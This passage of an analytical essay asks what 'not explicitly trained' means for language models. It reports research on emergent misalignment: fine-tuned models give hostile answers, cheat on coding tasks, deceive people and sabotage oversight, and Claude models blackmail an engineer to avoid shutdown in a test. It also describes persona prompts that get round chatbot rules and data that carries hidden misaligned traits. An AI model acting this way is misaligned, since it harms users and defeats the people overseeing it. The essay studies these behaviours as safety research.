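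A good test would use new problems with answers too long to guess, and a limit on attempts agreed in advance. The base model would get the prompt that suits it best and as much room to write as the trained model. If it failed a problem 10,000 times in a row, its success rate on that problem would very probably be below 0.03%. If the trained model then solved the same problem half the time, it would be hard to argue that training had only selected among solutions the base model already produced. Objectors would have a strong case if the base model regularly produced the trained model's solutions within the limit.

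A finer test is to intervene on the base model partway through a solution. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) does this on hard competition problems, and its subtitle attributes the difference RL makes to "a few decisions the base model would not make". If forcing a handful of choices is enough for the base model to finish most solutions, it must already have the skills for the remaining steps, though the choices themselves could still be new.

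None of these tests shows where the habit of checking came from, because the base model's training text includes examples of people checking their work. To find out, researchers would have to pretrain a model on text without passages in which writers catch their own mistakes, then reward it for correct answers over a run as long as R1-Zero's. If the model began to recheck its work, the habit could not have come directly from the text. If it never did, but an otherwise identical model pretrained on the full text did, the objectors would be right about R1-Zero's best-known behaviour.

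## Misbehaviour nobody trained for

DeepSeek wanted R1-Zero to reason well and rewarded it for correct answers. People also call a behaviour untrained when it results from training but developers neither wanted nor foresaw it. In the best-known case, training chatbots on faulty computer code made them hostile in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

### Code with hidden flaws

Jan Betley and colleagues announced this finding in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned chatbots, meaning they trained them a little further on a small dataset. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The replies did not mention the flaws.

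The fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary of the study. It also gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. They chose questions that might draw out such answers, so the 20% figure doesn't estimate how often they occur in ordinary conversations.

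The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It didn't appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a class. The second control is more informative because the replies still contained insecure code, but the code implied something different about the assistant. An assistant that hides a flaw from someone who trusts it is acting maliciously, or at least carelessly, while one that supplies a flawed example on request is being helpful.

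The fine-tuning data contained only code, so it didn't demonstrate hostile answers. Training on it didn't reward them either, because threatening humanity doesn't help a model predict a Python program, whereas box surfing helped the hide-and-seek agents win games. An objector who attributes the hostility to training data therefore has to look to pretraining.

### A character learned from text

According to the leading explanation, a model learns in pretraining how all kinds of people write. Fine-tuning on sabotage then makes the model more likely to write as the kind of character who commits sabotage, and that character behaves badly on other subjects too.

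The reasoning resembles Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning. In an invented example, the model starts with a probability of one in 10,000 that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant plants an unannounced flaw half the time and an honest one 1% of the time, so the malicious one is 50 times as likely to produce a flawed reply. After two such replies, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises to 20%, and after three it reaches 93%. If the user asked for the flaw, both assistants would supply it, so the replies would not change the probability. Fine-tuning adjusts weights instead of calculating these odds, but Wang and colleagues argue that it also shifts the model towards a malicious character, because such a character makes the flawed replies easier to predict.

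Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the activity of the first into features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained theirs, which had 2.1 million features, on GPT-4o's activity as it processed pretraining text. They ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad examples, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Then they strengthened each of these features in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making the model incoherent.

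The most powerful of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and it also responded to prompts that give a chatbot a persona to get round its rules. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. This is direct evidence that the feature affects the behaviour, though it doesn't show which documents created the feature.

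Other results from the same study suggest that the character existed before the fine-tuning. Training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers also made it misaligned, although a reward conveys far less than a written example. The model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning. The change was easy to reverse. After 35 small steps of training on secure code, only 0.1% of the insecure-code model's answers were still misaligned.

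*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation in its subtitle, that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment" and so removes a restraint. But Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their measure of misalignment, because of a few narrow problems. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned, much like the ordinary version. Since this model had little restraint to begin with, losing it can't fully explain the change.

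### Villains on web pages

If pretraining text supplied these characters, researchers should be able to find the kind of text responsible. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to four open models with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters. It found 25 features that could make a model misbehave, whereas features chosen at random almost never did. It then ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated 23 of these features. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces.

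Vetter and colleagues next fine-tuned models on such pages, tidied up and paired with suitable questions. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in Gemma 3, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. The researchers then had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same pages. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and remained mostly coherent. When the questions and answers were based on random pages, the rate was 4.0%. Both the villainous content and its form therefore affected the results. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one.

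The study can't confirm where the features came from. The models' pretraining text isn't public, so the researchers searched a similar collection. Also, a page that activates a feature may not have helped to create it.

Training data can cause misalignment without containing anything hostile. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Betley and colleagues' insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though a search of them for bad behaviour would have found only numbers.

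### Learning to cheat

In most of these experiments, researchers supplied bad examples on purpose. A company could produce a similar effect by accident if it rewards a model for passing tests and the model learns to pass them by cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that learning to cheat on coding tasks led to wider misbehaviour.

Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this. Their models that had learned to cheat on real coding problems gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but they deceived people more, made up more facts and sabotaged oversight of their work more often. The toxic persona feature was also more active in a model trained this way, so passing one test doesn't show that training left a model's character unchanged.

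The feature's activity also served as a warning when the training data mixed good and bad examples. It rose when only 5% of the examples were bad, while misaligned answers first appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

### Pretraining with and without text about AI

Objectors sometimes trace the misbehaviour to a more specific source, the many stories and essays on the web about machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. A chatbot that has learned to write as an AI may behave like the machines in them. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

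Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* with the same method as the bilingual ablations. They trained each model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, they used a list of banned terms to remove documents about AI or about other non-human minds behaving badly, which made up 9.3% of the main pretraining text. For others, they added artificial documents in which an AI faces a serious choice and acts either well or badly. These made up about 1% of the text when spread throughout training.

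The test had 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 questions, so training on them was close to training on the test task. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions. The table shows how often, in percent, each model chose the bad option when told it was an AI.

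| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After post-training | Base model, questions without documents | After post-training, questions without documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45 | 41 | 40 | 39 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 31 | 22 | 26 |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 51 | 27 | 40 | 19 |
| Bad conduct added only at the end | 74 | 48 | 68 | 43 |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9 | 12 | 6 | 10 |

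Removing the stories about AI lowered the rate of bad choices, and part of the difference remained after post-training. This supports the objection, although the filter also removed some text on science, software and military matters, so the missing stories may not explain the whole difference. Even without them, the base model chose the bad option 31% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option slightly less often than that. Only the model given bad examples at the end of pretraining clearly preferred the bad option.

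The third row is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the objection. After post-training, the model trained with examples of bad conduct added throughout chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. But when the bad examples came at the end, the model remained worse than the one trained on ordinary text. The effect of such text therefore depends on when it appears in training as well as how much of it there is.

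These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the team trained only one model for each mixture of text. The models' post-training did not include reinforcement learning for reasoning, which many companies now use. The results don't show how often a large model would act badly while doing real work.

Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. All four became emergently misaligned, including the one trained without most of the text about AI, and no pretraining mixture consistently gave better protection than the others. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't seem to require many stories about evil machines. The misbehaviour could still have come from the training data, though, because the filtered text contained plenty of human villains.

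### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic has blamed stories about AI for a different kind of misbehaviour. In 2025 it reported that in a fictional test, its Claude 4 models, like those of other companies, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The company later wrote on X that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*.

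The company's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It considers three explanations: post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training had generalized badly, or safety training had left a gap. The researchers favour the third. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas the test required it to use tools. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI from pretraining, "most likely" learned from science fiction.

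They offer two main pieces of evidence. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Both results fit the explanation, but if adding good stories helps, that doesn't show that bad ones caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues also greatly reduced misbehaviour with three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises people about their own ethical dilemmas, and this doesn't show that a lack of such conversations was the original cause. A stronger test would be to pretrain Claude without the science fiction and give it the same safety training.

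Futurism's *Blame Game* criticized Anthropic for shifting blame to the internet, including journalism and fiction about AI. The technical account partly supports this criticism, because Anthropic chose the training text and designed the safety training that left the gap. The Next Web (2026) objected that a blackmail message and the harm it does to the recipient are the same whether the model wanted to survive or was imitating a character who did.

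### Explained but not expected

The same point applies to emergent misalignment. A user who follows a model's harmful advice can get hurt even if every hostile answer can be traced to a villain in the pretraining text. If anything, this explanation is a reason for concern, because large collections of human writing will always contain villains, and a small amount of later training can make a model act like them.

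The explanation also doesn't make the behaviour predictable. The web contains patient teachers and honest programmers too, so an objector can find a source for almost any character a model adopts. A developer could predict the result only by knowing beforehand which character the model would adopt after training on a given dataset. Betley and colleagues' dataset appeared to teach bad coding, but training on it changed how GPT-4o talked about humanity. The change did not occur when the requests in the training data asked for the same kind of code for a class. A developer who checked only the code would have had no reason to expect either result.

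## What "not explicitly trained" can mean

"Not explicitly trained" has at least six meanings, and people on both sides of the dispute switch between them. For example, the hostile answers that Betley and colleagues drew from GPT-4o were untrained in the sense that nobody wanted or expected them, but in another sense they were trained, because the pretraining text contained many villains.

"Not explicitly trained" can mean that no one intended the ability, or that no one foresaw it. It can mean that the ability isn't an explicit term in the loss or reward. It can also mean that the training data contained no test questions, or no demonstrations of the task, or that the model would have the ability even without the relevant data. In the table, "yes" means that the ability counts as untrained in that sense. For systems that learned by self-play, "data" means human data.

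| Ability | Not intended | Not named in loss or reward | No test items in data | No demonstrations in data | Survives without the relevant data | Not foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, GPT-2 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Not tested | Yes |
| In-context learning, GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Varies by task | Partly | Partly, in smaller models | Disputable |
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Not tested | Unclear |
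| False-belief stories, GPT-4 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Not tested | Unclear |
| Strong chess, AlphaZero | No | No | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Box surfing, hide-and-seek agents | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rechecking its work, R1-Zero | Partly | Yes | – | No | Not tested | Unclear |
| Erdős–Sós proof, GPT-6 Astra | No | Unclear | Yes | No | Not tested | Partly |
| Hostile answers, GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes, in fine-tuning | Only in pretraining | Partly tested, in other models | Yes |

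Calling an ability untrained can mean either of two unrelated things, that the model was given no human examples of it or that its developers didn't set out to teach it. AlphaZero's chess fits the first meaning, since DeepMind wanted it to play well and rewarded it for winning, but gave it no human games. GPT-2's French fits only the second. Nobody at OpenAI set out to teach it French, but its training text contained French with translations.

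Whether an ability was intended or foreseen is a fact about the developers. If a second company had trained a copy of GPT-3 on the same text because it wanted a model that learns from examples in its prompt, the copy would have the same ability, but the ability would be intended. Foresight is hard to establish even for the original GPT-3. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that nobody had anticipated in-context learning in GPT-3, but OpenAI's researchers had put example translations in GPT-2's prompts a year earlier.

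Whether some entries count as "not explicitly trained" also depends on how broadly one describes the ability. No text contained Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, but many showed how to prove things about graphs.

### Two slogans that fit every case

The loss formula contains only the probabilities of tokens, so spelling and grammar don't appear in it, and neither does any other ability. Mathematics wouldn't appear in it even if developers trained a model on 600,000 maths problems, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, because such training changes the text, not the formula. People who call an ability emergent often point out that it is absent from the loss, but that is true of every ability, so it can't be used to distinguish untrained abilities from trained ones.

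In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that objective doesn't explain why the first can name pitchers from the 1970s but can't describe how to whisk an egg. The philosophers attribute the difference to the associations between tokens that each model has learned. Since the objective is the same, those associations must differ because the training text does.

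A model's abilities can also depend on the tools it has access to. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current models are next-token predictors, but describes one, GeneGPT, that can query genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Objectors say that the loss supervises everything. This is true of any ability that helps a model predict some token in the training text, and people write about nearly everything they do. Even the ability to write threats against humanity lowers the loss when the text contains a villain's speech. An objector who counts all of this as training can call an ability trained without looking at the data.

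The slogan also leaves out that a model may not learn an ability even when training rewards it. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were trained with the same objective and on the same text as the largest one, but they were worse at most of the tasks.

### Selection of and selection for

Biologists face a similar problem. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms reproduce, but many traits spread only because they accompany a useful one. The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a distinction for this in 1984. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) says that there is selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait if organisms with it do better on average, whatever the reason.

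He illustrated the distinction with a child's toy. As *From Toys to Games* describes it, the toy holds balls of different sizes and colours, and a stack of platforms, each with narrower holes than the one above. Only the smallest balls can reach the base. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Adding new balls would confirm this, because a small red one would fall through and a large green one would get stuck.

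Training changes a network's weights in directions that lower the loss. By analogy, training selects for an ability if using the ability lowers the loss and training strengthens it for that reason. In this sense, unlike in the two slogans, only some abilities are trained for. Addition is probably one of them, since the features that add last digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku were also active on journal citations, where a correct sum helps predict the year. Box surfing is another, because riding a box to the fort earned the seekers their reward.

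The hostile answers look more like the colour of the balls. Fine-tuning favoured code with hidden flaws, and the remarks about enslaving humanity came along with it. Betley and colleagues' control, in which users asked for insecure code for a class, works like the small red ball. The code was still flawed, but the malice was gone and the hostility didn't appear. The hostility therefore seems to accompany malice rather than flawed code as such.

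The distinction also matters for theory of mind. Suppose that in 99 of every 100 training stories about a moved object, the owner was out of the room (an invented figure). A model that always predicts the owner will look in the old place would be right in those 99, so only one story in 100 favours tracking what the owner saw over this shortcut. To find out which of the two a model learned, researchers need stories where they lead to different answers, such as Kosinski's controls.

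We can't answer such questions from the average loss. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* discusses another of Sober's examples, a population in which type A is more vulnerable to disease, type B is more vulnerable to predators, and both survive equally well overall. Disease still selects against A, and predators against B. Similarly, a habit could help a model on some text and hurt it on other text, leaving the average loss unchanged even though training both reinforced and weakened the habit. Trott's *How a model got its weights* notes that each point on a loss curve averages over many contexts, so the curve can't show which skills a model is learning at a given time.

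Several philosophical works apply similar ideas to language models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) comes closest to the idea of selection for. It treats training as a form of artificial selection, and the function of a configuration of weights as its role in minimizing the loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who argues that learning from feedback can stabilize some dispositions over others, much as natural selection does. On that view, a model's training history helps determine what counts as success for it.

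Grzankowski and colleagues also derive a thing's function from its history, though they don't use Sober's distinction. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers developed it to displace water and seem never to have reworked it for lubrication, so Grzankowski and colleagues class it as a water displacer. They argue that chatbots resemble Play-Doh, because post-training has optimized them to answer questions. By the same reasoning, a base model that translates would resemble WD-40, because it does something useful that its makers did not develop it to do.

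The analogy with evolution is limited because training adjusts one network rather than choosing among many. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that in a simple form of reinforcement learning, the weight on each response behaves like that response's share of a population. But their reply applies better to R1-Zero's training with rewards than to pretraining.

### Measuring what the data contributed

The most testable of the six senses is whether an ability survives without the relevant data. For a model of a stated size, trained on a stated number of tokens, one can define

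contribution of T = score with all the data − score without data of kind T.

The model didn't need T if the contribution is close to zero, but couldn't do without it if the contribution is close to the whole score minus what guessing would give.

The table shows this for three choices of T in Briakou and colleagues' experiments on translation into English, in BLEU points and as a share of the full-data score.

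| Text removed (T) | Contribution at 1 billion parameters | Contribution at 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | 7.4 (59%) | 1.8 (8%) |
| All bilingual text | 8.6 (69%) | 1.6 (7%) |
| All non-English text | 11.4 (91%) | 6.7 (28%) |

Whether a model of this kind needs translations to translate therefore depends on its size. It also depends on what counts as T. In the lecture slides *Facts on LLMs*, Rogers (2025) asks which of these the training text would have to lack for GPT-3's translation to count as emergent: word lists, translated word lists, parallel texts, or any French. Nobody expects a model to translate a language it has never encountered, so anyone who calls translation emergent has to choose one of the first three.

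For other abilities, T is much harder to bound. Nearly all fiction, and much news and gossip, depends on what people believe. A model trained without any of it would probably be worse at English in general, so a lower score on false-belief stories wouldn't show what the model had lost. Researchers can partly control for this by testing unrelated abilities. When Shao and colleagues removed bilingual documents, translation scores collapsed while most others hardly moved, so a general decline probably doesn't explain the collapse.

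Substitute data causes two problems. First, different kinds of text can teach the same thing. Suppose a model scores 20 with all its data, 19 without translations, 19 without bilingual dictionaries and 4 without either. Each kind seems to contribute one point, but together they contribute 16. Second, researchers usually replace T with other data, so they measure the difference between T and its replacement. Briakou and colleagues replaced translations with other bilingual text, which may itself have helped. Qorib and colleagues avoided much of this problem by separating translations from their originals instead of removing them.

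The contribution also isn't a share of the credit. On Chan and colleagues' image sequences, in-context learning needed both bursty data and a transformer. Removing either could remove the whole ability, so each would get 100% of the credit.

Chance can also affect the result of an ablation. Trott describes research on copies of a model that trained on the same data in the same order but started from different random weights. Their predictions converged early in training and then diverged, and the smaller models showed less sign of converging again. With only one run per mixture, researchers could mistake such a difference for an effect of the data, so they should repeat each run. They should also report when in training they measured. In other work that Trott discusses, small models' predictions first resembled simple word frequencies and then statistics of pairs and longer sequences, so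 removing T might have little effect early in training and a large effect later.

All this is expensive for large models. Training PaLM once took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens. Training three times on each of Briakou and colleagues' four mixtures would take 12 such runs. Rogers and Luccioni cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so 12 runs at that price would cost over $1.2 billion. Researchers therefore rely on smaller models, but the results may not carry over to large ones.

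### Rogers and Luccioni's challenge

Anna Rogers, of the IT University of Copenhagen, and Sasha Luccioni, of the AI company Hugging Face, argue that nobody has established emergence in the sense that matters. They begin with four ways in which researchers use "emergent property":

1. The model has it without explicit training for it.
2. The model learned it from the pretraining data.
3. Larger models have it and smaller ones don't.
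4. It appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

They reject the last three. A property learned from data is simply a learned property. A larger model has more capacity to learn from test-like data, so a difference between sizes needs no further explanation. Sudden jumps may come from the choice of metric, and models come in too few sizes to show that a jump is sharp.

That leaves the absence of explicit training, which they think can mean two things. The first is that the developers didn't know the model had trained on the ability. In that case, they write, training a language model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". Their example is chess, where ChatGPT produces plausible but often illegal moves, as one would expect from a model trained on many records of games.

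"Not explicitly trained" can also mean that the model had no exposure to training data for the property. Proving this requires showing that nothing in the training text could have been the basis for the model's output. Outsiders can't do that when the training data is secret. Rogers and Luccioni say that even for open models, researchers lack a method for relating an output to the amount and kinds of evidence in the text. New test questions don't solve the problem, because they may closely resemble old ones. In three question-answering benchmarks, about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training data. OpenAI could also have trained on questions that researchers had typed into its models.

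They therefore ask for access to training data as well as models, search indexes of that data, and methods for linking outputs to possible evidence in it. They want researchers to stop using closed models as baselines but still see a use for auditing them. In *Language-Models-as-a-Service*, La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem with models that companies offer only through a website or programming interface. Outsiders can't trace where an allegedly emergent ability came from, and they can't repeat the tests once companies replace old models.

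Rogers still held this position in 2025. Her slides report a survey of 220 language researchers and doctoral students. Most equated emergence with something like generalization, and most didn't believe in emergence. Those answers are hard to reconcile, since few researchers would deny that models generalize at all. The respondents may have had different kinds of generalization in mind.

One reply to Rogers and Luccioni is that their two readings leave out the most interesting cases. A model's training data may include plenty of relevant text but no demonstration of the task or the method. The models that Shao and colleagues trained without bilingual documents still matched sentences across languages. GPT-J learned the circles it uses for addition from text that contains numbers, but there is no sign that any text describes them. These abilities don't meet the stricter reading, because they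 have a basis in the data. They don't fit the other reading either, which covers lessons that the text contains but the developers don't know about.

The stricter reading may also be impossible to satisfy. A network that learns only from text must base everything it learns at least partly on evidence in that text, and Bommasani and colleagues never claimed otherwise. If that alone disqualifies an ability from being emergent, we know without any research that pretraining can't produce emergent abilities.

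Later work has partly answered the complaint about methods. Researchers have used ablations, new open collections of training text and data attribution to link particular abilities to particular kinds of text, though only in small models or samples. The results are mixed but still informative.

Later systems also cast doubt on Rogers and Luccioni's claim that language models, unlike programs for chess and Go, must get new knowledge from sources that people create, so computation can take them only as far as the data goes. Rewards for correct answers now give models information that isn't in their pretraining text, and Astra proved a conjecture that had no known proof. Rogers and Luccioni allow for some generalization "within a space sufficiently covered by data", and one could say that the methods in Astra's proof were within that space. But unless someone can say beforehand where the space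 ends, anything a model does can be said to fall within it.

### What would prove either side wrong

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, make a similar complaint about the other side. They distinguish two claims about larger models. The first is that the loss falls with computation according to a power law. If the exponent is −0.1, ten times the computation should multiply the loss by about 0.79. This claim would be false if the loss stopped falling. The second is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. No result could contradict this claim, because it includes no specific ability or date. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want its supporters to predict exactly which abilities will appear.

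That is a reasonable demand, but it can't apply to abilities called emergent because no one foresaw them, since predicting one would make it foreseen. Supporters could still list 100 tasks on which today's models score at chance and predict that a model with ten times the computation will beat chance on at least ten of them, without saying which. Claims about a particular ability in an existing model are easier to test, as the count of sums in GPT-3's training text showed.

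If supporters of the training-data objection enlarge T after each experiment, as they could with addition, the objection becomes unfalsifiable. Researchers can test each new T with another ablation, but an objector who will never name a final T isn't making a claim about the data.

The objection also cannot be tested if there is no limit on what counts as similar to a test question. Rogers and Luccioni are right that a newly written question may resemble an old one. But if that possibility is enough to dismiss every success on new questions, their statement that there is no evidence for emergence would remain true whatever models did. To avoid this, objectors need to choose a measure of similarity before they see the scores.

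Both sides could bet on the result of an ablation after agreeing on the size of the model, the amount of training, T and a threshold. Suppose they had agreed before Briakou and colleagues' experiments that translation would count as dependent on translated text if removing that text cut the score by at least half. The objectors would have won at one billion parameters and lost at eight billion. They could reply that the filters had missed some translations, but then they would have to say how many the larger model needed, and another experiment could check that number.
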